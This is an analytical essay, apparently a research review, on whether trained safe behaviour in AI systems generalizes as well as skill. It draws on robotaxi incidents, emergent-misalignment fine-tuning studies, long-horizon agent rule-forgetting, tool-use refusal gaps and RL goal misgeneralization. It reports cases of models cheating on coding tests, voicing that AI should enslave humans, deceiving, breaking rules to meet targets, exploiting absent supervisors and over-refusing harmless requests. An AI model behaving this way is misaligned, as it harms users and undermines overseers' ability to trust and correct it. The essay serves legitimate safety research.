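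Whether a stalled car is safe depends on where it stops and who needs the road. It has passive safety, but it may force other drivers into the oncoming lane, delay an ambulance, or leave its passengers stuck in rising water. None of this would appear as a collision in the car's own record. After the July gridlock, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, responded by asking for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

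Stalling is more dangerous in a fleet because the cars run the same software and can all fail at once. If 1,000 cars each stall at random once in 1,000 hours of driving, the city has to deal with about one stalled car an hour. If a power cut stops a tenth of them, the city has to deal with 100 at once, when emergency services are already busy.

Remote help can run short in the same way. Asking for help is a sensible precaution for one car, but it can bring a fleet to a halt when many cars ask at once. Suppose 20 remote workers each need half a minute to answer a question, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 200 cars at dark junctions each send a question every two minutes, 100 questions arrive each minute and the queue grows by 60 a minute.

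These events can't show which kind of failure is more common. Recalls deal with safety defects, so they mostly record cars that drove on when they shouldn't have. Stalled cars become news when dozens block city streets, but a single car that waits too long at a junction is rarely recorded.

### Crash rates and rare situations

Waymo's average safety record is good. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's December 2025 statement that its cars had one twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. A fair comparison has to use human driving on the same kinds of road and in the same weather, because Waymo keeps its cars out of some conditions that people drive in.

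Even a fair average says little about any one rare situation. Suppose a situation makes up 0.03 per cent of driving, and a Waymo's risk of injuring a pedestrian in it is 100 times its usual risk. The car's total risk is then

$$0.9997 + 0.0003\times 100 \approx 1.03$$

times what it would otherwise be. An advantage of 12 to 1 over human drivers would shrink only to about 11.7 to 1. Yet if human drivers are no more dangerous than usual in that situation, the Waymo would be about eight times as dangerous as they are.

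The school-bus violations were invisible in this way. Waymo received the 12 citations in about seven weeks, between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, which makes one citation per 1.2 million miles. But most of those miles involved no school bus. If a car met a stopped bus once every 20,000 miles, the fleet would have met about 700 and received a citation at about one in 60. The citation count also excludes violations that no police officer or camera recorded, including the first one known to Waymo, which it found through its own monitoring.

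## Whether trained good behaviour in language models holds as widely as their skills

The broader claim about alignment is mostly about systems such as large language models, which answer questions, write code and, as agents, operate software tools. Developers first train a model to predict a huge body of text (pretraining), then train it further for skill and good behaviour. In 2023, researchers proposed that good behaviour might fail in unfamiliar settings because safety training covers fewer domains than pretraining. Several studies have since measured both skill and behaviour after a change in a model's training or use.

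### Reading about good behaviour

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Korbak, Raymond and colleagues tested whether training a model on documents about well-behaved AI systems improves its own behaviour. They made three copies of a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained the first on 230,000 invented news articles, lectures, film plots and similar documents in which an AI chose the aligned action. They trained the second on as many documents in which the AI misbehaved, and the third on neither set. They then gave all three the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

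The copy trained on documents about good behaviour chose the aligned answer most often on multiple-choice questions close to the documents' content, and the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour chose it least often. The gap was smaller for questions from an AI safety textbook. These two copies scored about the same in most chat tests, which covered behaviours such as deception and blackmail. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly. Their scores on graduate-level science questions and competitive programming did not differ significantly either.

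The documents taught no skill, so although good behaviour appeared to fade with distance while skill held up, the equal skill scores don't show how far a skill would have spread if the model had learned it from the same amount of text. A fairer test would train another copy of the model on 230,000 documents about an unfamiliar programming language and check whether they still helped after the reasoning training. Korbak and colleagues also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so their result is weak evidence about released models, which do receive it.

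The copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the copy trained on documents about good behaviour on a benchmark of hard choices about human well-being, but worse on blackmail. The researchers have no good explanation, but suggest that documents of either kind may draw the model's attention to alignment failures and so help later training to instil good behaviour.

### Rewarding good behaviour

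Another OpenAI team found much broader effects when it rewarded good behaviour directly. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 domains, including health, law, education and engineering. In one conversation, a manager wants to update the software of 620 working robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for a visitor. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic gain.

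These conversations made up 5 per cent of the model's reinforcement learning, and the rest was standard. A baseline model received the same amount of training, all of it standard. On new conversations of the same kind, the model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406. The model also did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment, safety and benefit to users, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

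A separate run limited the 5 per cent to health conversations. That model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and the average gain was 11.3 points. On impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although none of the health conversations concerned code. When the researchers instead left out health and science, the model still improved on health tests.

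The main model kept its skills. It scored 76.2 per cent on graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5 for the baseline, and 30.5 per cent on a software engineering test, compared with 23.4. It also refused more often on the alignment tests, in 23.9 per cent of answers compared with 13.2. But refusals don't explain the whole gain on those tests, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 when the researchers compared only questions both models had answered.

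The gain was smaller on the 16 of the 53 tests that used data from real users. It averaged 3.6 points on those tests, which implies an average of about 11.5 on the other 37. Jagadeesh and colleagues also accept that tests on different subjects may depend on the same tendency. A test about medical claims and one about cheating in code both call for honesty, so they may be more similar than they look.

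The difference in method probably explains much of the contrast with the document experiment. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the 5 per cent of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the 15 traits, none of ten representative tests improved significantly, so encountering the situations was not enough by itself. Timing may also matter. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good behaviour throughout reinforcement learning, while Korbak and colleagues supplied their documents first and then trained only for skill, which may have overwritten the documents' effect.

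### Narrow bad training that spreads

Bad behaviour learned on a narrow task can also spread to unrelated ones. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) described a model that learned to write insecure code without telling the user and then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. It then wrote insecure code in more than 80 per cent of new coding tasks and gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, compared with none before the training. With GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50 per cent.

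Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intention behind the code matters as well as its content. The spread was also limited, since misaligned answers were more common when the researchers asked for answers in the format of the training data.

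Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured this effect of distance. Before harmful training, they recorded a model's internal activity on the training examples and on 822 test prompts. The further a prompt was from the average training example, the less harmful the model's answers to it tended to be after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half.

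Researchers disagree about why the behaviour spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces it to a pattern of internal activity that a model has before the harmful training. Blocking this pattern during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Li and colleagues doubt that one pattern explains every case. They found a pattern in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, but the second model became more misaligned.

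Behaviour learned from good examples can also generalize too far. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) uses training examples in which sharing data is right, such as giving open-source code to other researchers, and then tests the model on app users' private data. The tendency to share may generalize well and still be wrong in the new setting.

### Misalignment with and without lost skill

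A model may give a harmful answer because it has lost skill, so researchers need to measure skill as well. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, did this for eight models, each of which they trained separately on 13 harmful datasets. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out questions on the subject of the training data. If a behaviour's rate was *r* before training and *r*′ after it, its score was

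$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r},$$

the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. A rise from 50 to 75 per cent therefore gives 0.5. The table shows averages over all the datasets. Capability combines tests of science, arithmetic and following instructions, and coherence is the share of answers that made sense.

| Model | Increase in bad behaviour, Δ | Change in capability, points | Change in coherence, points |
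|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Four of the models kept their capability while their behaviour clearly worsened, but they also lost between 11 and 27 points of coherence, which is itself a skill. Gemma-4-31B is a clearer case of behaviour worsening without a loss of skill. Its capability and coherence hardly changed, but its deception score rose by 0.425. If it had deceived in 60 per cent of the relevant tests before training, an increase of that size would mean 77 per cent afterwards.

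This is still a lopsided test of the broader claim, because the researchers chose training data that teach bad behaviour. Training on wrong arithmetic might have damaged skill more. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) offers a slightly fairer comparison, since some of its models were trained on harmless examples of tool use. Even these models did worse on tests of toxicity, truthfulness and gender bias, but no worse on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. However, MMLU mostly measures knowledge from pretraining, which a little extra training may barely disturb.

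*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies for emergent misalignment can hide it until something in the prompt triggers it. A repaired model may therefore pass the standard questions and still misbehave on other prompts.

### Rules from earlier in a long task

A longer conversation can change an agent's circumstances without any further training. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, built 103 scenarios in which a user sets a task and a safety rule, such as cleaning up an inbox but asking before deleting any email. The conversation then moves on to harmless matters, and later the user asks the agent to resume the task without repeating the rule. The table compares these long conversations, which had 56 to 160 turns, with short ones. It counts a task as completed whether or not the agent completed it safely.

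| Model | Completed, short | Completed, long | Completed unsafely, short | Completed unsafely, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 88.7% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.6% | 89.3% | 1.0% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.2% | 82.5% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.5% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 88.3% | 86.2% | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 95.2% | 78.1% | 4.1% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.1% | 28.5% | 4.9% | 25.0% |

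Every model produced unsafe completions more often, while most completed nearly as many tasks as before. This is the competent but unsafe outcome that the thesis predicts, and both measurements come from the same runs.

However, the user repeated the task at the end of the conversation but not the rule. When the user repeated both, GPT-5.5 completed only 1.0 per cent of the long tasks unsafely. The agent still followed the rule when reminded of it but often failed to apply it from memory, which is arguably a lack of skill. Testing the agent on an equally early instruction unrelated to safety, such as writing all file names in French, would show whether it fails to apply safety rules more often than other instructions.

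Safety rules might do worse than skills because agents often compress a long history into a summary. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that a method designed to keep information useful for the task can drop a rule that hasn't come up again. But models also become less competent on long tasks. In tests described in the same survey, models ran a simulated vending-machine business, and every model strayed from the task in some runs and rarely recovered.

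### From chat to tools

Developers have trained models to refuse harmful requests mostly in chat, where a model produces only text. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that all six models they tested sometimes refused a request in text while carrying it out through tool calls.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested five models on matching requests with and without tools in finance, healthcare, education and law. Under ordinary prompts, between 10 and 52 per cent of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Some of these failures may be due to inconsistent refusals rather than tools. If a model refuses a borderline request only 80 per cent of the time, it would comply with a fifth of the requests it had refused once when asked again in chat.

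The model with the lowest failure rate, Command R, also used tools least. It made a tool call for 40 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 83 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B. Under ordinary prompts, every call it made in response to a harmful request was unsafe. Its low failure rate is therefore partly due to how seldom it made calls. The figures for harmless requests also don't measure how well a model did the task, only how often it made a call.

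*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) scored agents from 0 to 3 on both safety and helpfulness in 144 simulated tasks. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's medicine without saying how much. A safe agent would ask for the dose, but many agents guessed. All but one of the 19 openly available models scored above 2 for helpfulness, and none scored above 1.8 for safety. This suggests that safety training from chat had not carried over well to these tasks. But GPT-5 scored 2.49 for helpfulness and 2.62 for safety, so the pattern is not inevitable.

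Plaut then trained four of the open models for safety on half of the tasks and trained the resulting models for helpfulness. The share of the safety gain that survived was

$$\frac{S_{\text{both}}-S_{\text{help}}}{S_{\text{safe}}-S_{\text{help}}},$$

where *S* is the safety score on the other half of the tasks and the subscripts show which training the model received. If helpfulness training alone gave a score of 1.5, safety training alone 2.5, and both in sequence 2.34, the share would be 84 per cent. That was the actual average. In the opposite order, only 4 to 11 per cent of the helpfulness gain survived. Safe behaviour was therefore the more durable of the two, contrary to the broader claim, although Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was simply too weak.

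### Other languages

Most safety training is in English, so prompts in other languages can test how widely it holds. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training in English alone does not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm. Safety carries over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in languages with little training text were only weakly connected to the internal patterns models use for safety in English.

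Models are also less fluent in such languages, which makes it hard to tell a loss of safety from a loss of skill. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested ten languages after training in four of them. Safety transferred to new languages but remained inadequate in Swahili and Javanese, mainly because the model wrote invalid answers, which the test counted as safety failures.

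Models can also become more cautious in new settings without being able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. According to *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), some models gained about as much safety in other languages as in English but refused more harmless requests in those languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) argues that safety depends on culture as well as language, so translated English tests may miss local kinds of harm.

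### What a fair comparison needs

A fair study would measure a skill and a form of good behaviour in the same model, before and after the same change, and count refusals and incoherent answers separately. Domingues and colleagues come closest. The model would also need to learn both in the same way. Only Plaut does this, training agents for safety and helpfulness with one method on one set of tasks, but then tests them after more training rather than in a new environment. Shen and colleagues did change the environment, but in their experiments only the safety rule depended on the agent's memory.

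The tests of skill and behaviour should also be equally far from the training data. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a useful way to choose such tests, which is to keep the cause of the failure the same and change the scenario, the subject or the format. The direction of the change also matters, as in the example in *Broadening the training set for alignment* of a program that has learned to recognize forks with three to five tines and then has to judge one with two. In the document experiment, the skill tests resembled the reasoning training, while the agent tests were far from the documents, so the comparison favoured skill.

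None of these studies meets all of these conditions, but researchers could adapt the health experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues. They would reward one model for honesty in health conversations and another for correct diagnoses in the same conversations. They would then test honesty and fault-finding in engineering, and compare how much of each model's improvement in health carried over. Honesty and diagnosis should start out equally reliable, because otherwise the result could depend on the scale used to measure improvement.

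## What experiments with explicit costs can and cannot show about alignment

Most experiments in safe reinforcement learning use a cost that the simulator counts exactly, such as one unit per contact. The broader claim about alignment is about what an AI system tries to do, which no simulator counts. How much evidence the experiments provide about that claim depends on why agents exceed their cost limits after a distribution shift.

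### Three causes of a violation

Suppose the delivery robot runs into a customer in its new warehouse. It may have lacked the control to stop on a wet floor. It may have misjudged the danger because it couldn't tell the customer's grey coat from the grey wall behind. Or it may have detected the customer and driven on because it had the wrong goal. Everyone in the training warehouse wore an orange vest, and it had learned to avoid vests instead of people. The first two are failures of skill, but the broader claim is about wrong goals.

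In most CMDP studies, the researchers supply a correct cost function and keep it the same after the shift. Wibowo and colleagues treat a change in the reward as a separate kind of shift. In their example, the penalty for hitting an obstacle falls from the equivalent of 100,000 moves to the equivalent of 10. An agent that still made long detours after this change would be moving competently but following outdated priorities. Studies of constrained agents usually change the dynamics or the layout instead, so the violations they record mostly reflect failures of skill.

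There are exceptions, because a correct signal doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the right goal, as the CoinRun agents showed. An outdated Lagrange multiplier can also give an agent a slightly wrong goal. If the delivery robot plans its routes with a fixed penalty of 16 points per contact, it will take a shortcut that gains 10 metres even on a wet floor where the shortcut adds 0.5 contacts, because it gains 10 points and loses only 8. It would exceed its budget of 0.2 contacts even if it predicted this exactly and steered perfectly.

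Safety proofs for such agents tend to address only failures of skill. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict the chance of a future failure, then used it to block risky actions while a robot learned a new task. Their proof assumes that the network's predictions are accurate, that its training data cover the situations in the new task, and that a safe action is always available. The robot may misjudge danger if the predictions are wrong or the data incomplete, and it cannot avoid danger if no safe action exists. The proof needs no assumption about the robot's goal, because the network blocks unsafe actions whatever the policy would choose.

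### Telling the causes apart

Researchers can check whether the agent's own cost estimate predicted the violation, whether the violation persists when a safe action is easy, and whether more capacity or data removes it.

| Cause | Agent's own cost estimate | When a safe action is easy | With more capacity or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of control | Rises, but often too late | Violation disappears | Violation becomes rarer, unless no action could prevent it |
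| Misjudged danger | Stays too low | Violation persists | Violation becomes rarer |
| Wrong goal | May be high, but the agent proceeds anyway | Violation persists | Violation may persist or get worse |

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* compared cost critics' predictions with the true cost, averaged over 1,000 episodes, for two standard algorithms. The critics consistently underestimated the cost, which suggests that they misjudged danger even though the simulator supplied the correct cost. But the paper measured this during training, not after the environment changed. The car that crashed in the slippery zone is a better example of misjudgement after a shift, since its models' predictions agreed until the crash.

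A high cost estimate is harder to interpret, because a critic's predictions do not always match what the policy does. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was there. When they made the wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, leaving the positions its critic valued most. Similarly, a cost critic could predict danger while the policy continued toward it. The check is more reliable for agents that choose their actions by planning with their own estimates.

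The grid experiments in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* come close to applying the other two checks, although the agents had no cost budget. Each map had 25 squares, with one goal worth 1 point and one square of lava worth −1. An agent could reach the lava only by stepping onto it from a neighbouring square, so it nearly always had a harmless alternative, and lack of control therefore explains few of the deaths. Averaging nine separately trained networks made deaths rarer, as one would expect if each network made its own misjudgements, whereas networks with the same wrong goal would all have made the same mistake. The paper also cites earlier work on similar grids in which agents trained on 10,000 maps generalized perfectly. Together, these results make misjudged danger the most likely cause of the deaths.

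The same researchers found no such improvement in CoinRun, where an agent that has jumped towards lava cannot change course in mid-air. Disagreement among the networks helped predict a fall one step ahead, but was less useful ten steps ahead, when the agent could still have stayed on the ground. An agent can therefore lose control because of a misjudgement it made a few steps earlier.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a test in which an agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, and the researchers then move the bridge up or down by one square. The new route is as easy to walk as the old one. But an agent trained on a single map may only have memorized a sequence of moves, so walking into the lava is not evidence that it learned the wrong goal.

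Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave this test to language models as text, without training them on it. GPT-5-mini averaged −34 points, where the best possible score was about 40. In one run, it reasoned that it was lined up with the safe gap when it was still below a lava square, and then moved up. Its written reasoning clearly shows that it misjudged the danger. A version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length before acting averaged −7, compared with −55 for a version that doesn't, so more reasoning seems to have removed much of the problem.

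A model can also behave safely because of a mistake. In another test, the reasoning version of Qwen scored close to the maximum for letting itself be shut down. It had mistaken the square that triggered the shutdown for an object to collect.

More capacity may not help an agent with a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of its surroundings and a biased estimate of reward. Improving the model makes the agent more competent, but the agent uses that competence to pursue the biased goal.

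More varied data can also correct a wrong goal, which complicates the check. In one game in *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents gained a point for each apple, lost a point for each collision with a monster, and could pick up shields to protect themselves. Agents trained in 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone, so they collected fewer apples, but agents trained in 100-step episodes did not. Researchers should therefore add more data of the same kind before they add variety, because more of the same may correct a misjudgement but gives an agent no reason to abandon a wrong goal that works well in training. The agents that kept collecting shields were also too protective, which is the opposite of what the thesis predicts.

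Different shifts can reveal different failures in the same agent. Another agent in the paper had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the partner skilfully, despite penalties it could observe. The first change revealed a loss of skill and the second a wrong goal, so testing only one would have missed the other failure.

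In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models tasks in which a performance target conflicted with a rule. Eleven of them broke rules, and seven of these later judged at least 82 per cent of their own violations unethical. This suggests that ignorance of the rules was not the main problem, though a model may recognize in hindsight a violation it overlooked at the time.

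Langosco and colleagues proposed a formula for distinguishing a wrong goal from a loss of skill, and it works well in a small grid. It gave a 99.99 per cent probability that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and a 7 per cent probability for an agent that had lost its skill. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

The distinction is even less clear outside the laboratory. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that a wrong goal may make a system bad at its task, in which case developers are unlikely to deploy it. The wrong goals in deployed systems may therefore be mostly those that don't interfere with useful work.

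### How constrained agents differ from advanced AI systems

The agents in *AI Safety Gridworlds* used networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each and had no experience outside their grids. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about lava before its safety training begins. Small agents are therefore more likely to cause harm out of ignorance, which exaggerates the evidence for the broader claim. But they also lose their task skills more easily, which hides the competent misbehaviour expected under the claim, so the net bias could go in either direction.

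Constrained agents also can't reason about what their designers intended. A system that can might work out what an incomplete rule was meant to cover, so experiments with simple agents could make alignment look too fragile. They could also make it look too robust, because such a system might behave well only under supervision. One test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* penalizes an agent for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, although the designers want it to avoid the shortcut always. The four models that Çağatan and Zhao tested took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they were not exploiting the supervisor's absence, though a more capable model might.

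Researchers usually freeze a policy before testing it in a new environment. This exaggerates lasting failures of skill, because a robot that kept learning might soon adapt to a wet floor. But it probably understates failures of alignment. A central argument for the broader claim is that experience corrects an agent's skills but not its goals. If so, the gap between the two would grow as the agent kept learning, and tests of a frozen agent can't show that growth.

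Experiments with explicit costs also differ from alignment in practice because their costs are exact. Developers have to infer much of what people want from examples and judgements, which contain errors. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robots that learn rewards from people, warns that a learned reward can give arbitrary or misleading values to situations unlike those in training. Experiments with exact costs leave out this source of failure and so make alignment look easier than it is. Inference errors do not always cause harm, however. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) inferred constraints from the behaviour of one simulated robot and applied them to robots with different bodies. With two comparison methods, the new robots had zero cost but earned less reward than a robot trained without any constraints. Their inferred constraints were probably too broad.

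### What the experiments can show

Experiments with explicit costs can show that success at a task does not guarantee safety. In one test in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020), two comparison methods each earned a reward of nearly 1,200, but one caused a catastrophe in every iteration. Anyone who looked only at reward would have rated them equally. This lesson does not depend on a theory of goals, and it applies to any AI system whose developers measure only task performance.

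They can also show whether making either task performance or constraint satisfaction more robust helps the other. Training the simulated walkers and cart-poles for robust return did little to help them satisfy the constraint. In the lava grids, agents that could see the whole map instead of only the squares around them reached the goal in more of the new maps. They died about as often, because they could see neighbouring lava with either view.

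What an agent learns about avoiding risky actions can carry over to a new task. Srinivasan and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at 0.3 metres per second, then had it learn to run at 0.4. It fell in around 5 per cent of attempts when a network trained on the first task blocked risky actions, and about three times as often without that network. This is evidence that researchers can train some safety knowledge separately from the task and transfer it, although they counted the falls while the robot was still learning to run.

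Engineers could also measure how the gap between safety and competence changes when the delivery robot trains with rare rather than common contacts, or well below its cost budget rather than at it. If training well below the budget removed the gap, the gap would be weak evidence about alignment, because a language model's honesty usually has no budget for training to use up. To test the effect of feedback, engineers could let the robot keep learning in the new warehouse from reward alone, cost alone, both or neither. Its safety would probably decline with reward alone, so the more useful measurements would be how quickly it declined and how much occasional cost feedback slowed the decline.

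### A role-swap experiment

Safety and task performance usually differ in so many ways that an experiment can't show which difference causes a gap in how reliably they generalize. A role-swap experiment would use two harmless signals that are equally frequent, equally difficult and equally easy to observe. In half of the training runs, one signal would be the reward and the other the constraint, and in the other half they would swap roles.

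No published experiment appears to have done this, so what follows is a proposal. The lava grids are a partial precedent, since each map had one goal and one lava square with rewards of equal size. But the agent had to approach the goal and avoid the lava, and both were part of the reward. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) comes closer to changing a signal's role. It splits a learned reward into a task part and a constraint part, then uses the constraint part as a cost in a new environment with a new task, but it doesn't exchange the two parts.

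Suppose a robot has a fixed time to collect blue and orange tokens. The tokens of each colour have mirror-image positions, and each further token takes longer to reach. In some runs, the robot maximizes the number of blue tokens while collecting at least 12 orange ones on average. In the others, it maximizes orange tokens while collecting at least 12 blue ones. A minimum fits the CMDP if each required token has a cost of −1 and the budget is −12. The researchers choose the time limit so that the best policy collects 12 of each colour. With orange as the constraint, the robot maximizes

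$$J_{\text{blue}}+\lambda\,(J_{\text{orange}}-12).$$

Because the layout treats the colours alike, getting one more orange token means giving up about one blue token, so λ should settle near 1. The final objective then weights both colours equally, which gives no reason to expect a gap.

The researchers then make the floor slippery, so that the robot has time for only 20 tokens. Possible results include the following.

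| Result | Blue as reward, orange as constraint | Orange as reward, blue as constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Gap follows the role | 11 blue, 9 orange | 9 blue, 11 orange |
| Gap follows the colour | 11 blue, 9 orange | 11 blue, 9 orange |
| No gap | 10 blue, 10 orange | 10 blue, 10 orange |

The robot misses its minimum of 12 in every cell, so counting breaches could not distinguish these results. The strong form of the thesis predicts a gap that follows the role, which would have to come from the training process because the final objective treats the colours equally. It could arise because errors in a cost critic do more damage than errors in a reward critic, as Wu and colleagues explained. To rule out an error that was already present, the researchers should measure both colours again on the original floor before changing it.

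Most safety constraints require an agent to avoid something rather than collect tokens. A second version could use blue and orange obstacles and a robot that moves forward at a fixed speed and can only steer, so it can't stay safe by standing still. The robot would minimize contacts with one colour while keeping contacts with the other below a limit. The researchers could then make one colour rarer, or stop reporting it after training, to measure how much of an ordinary safety gap each change reproduces.

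Even a clear role effect would have limited relevance to alignment, because developers often train language models to behave well by rewarding answers that graders prefer, so good behaviour is part of the reward. A weakness specific to constraints would matter mainly for AI systems trained with explicit ones.
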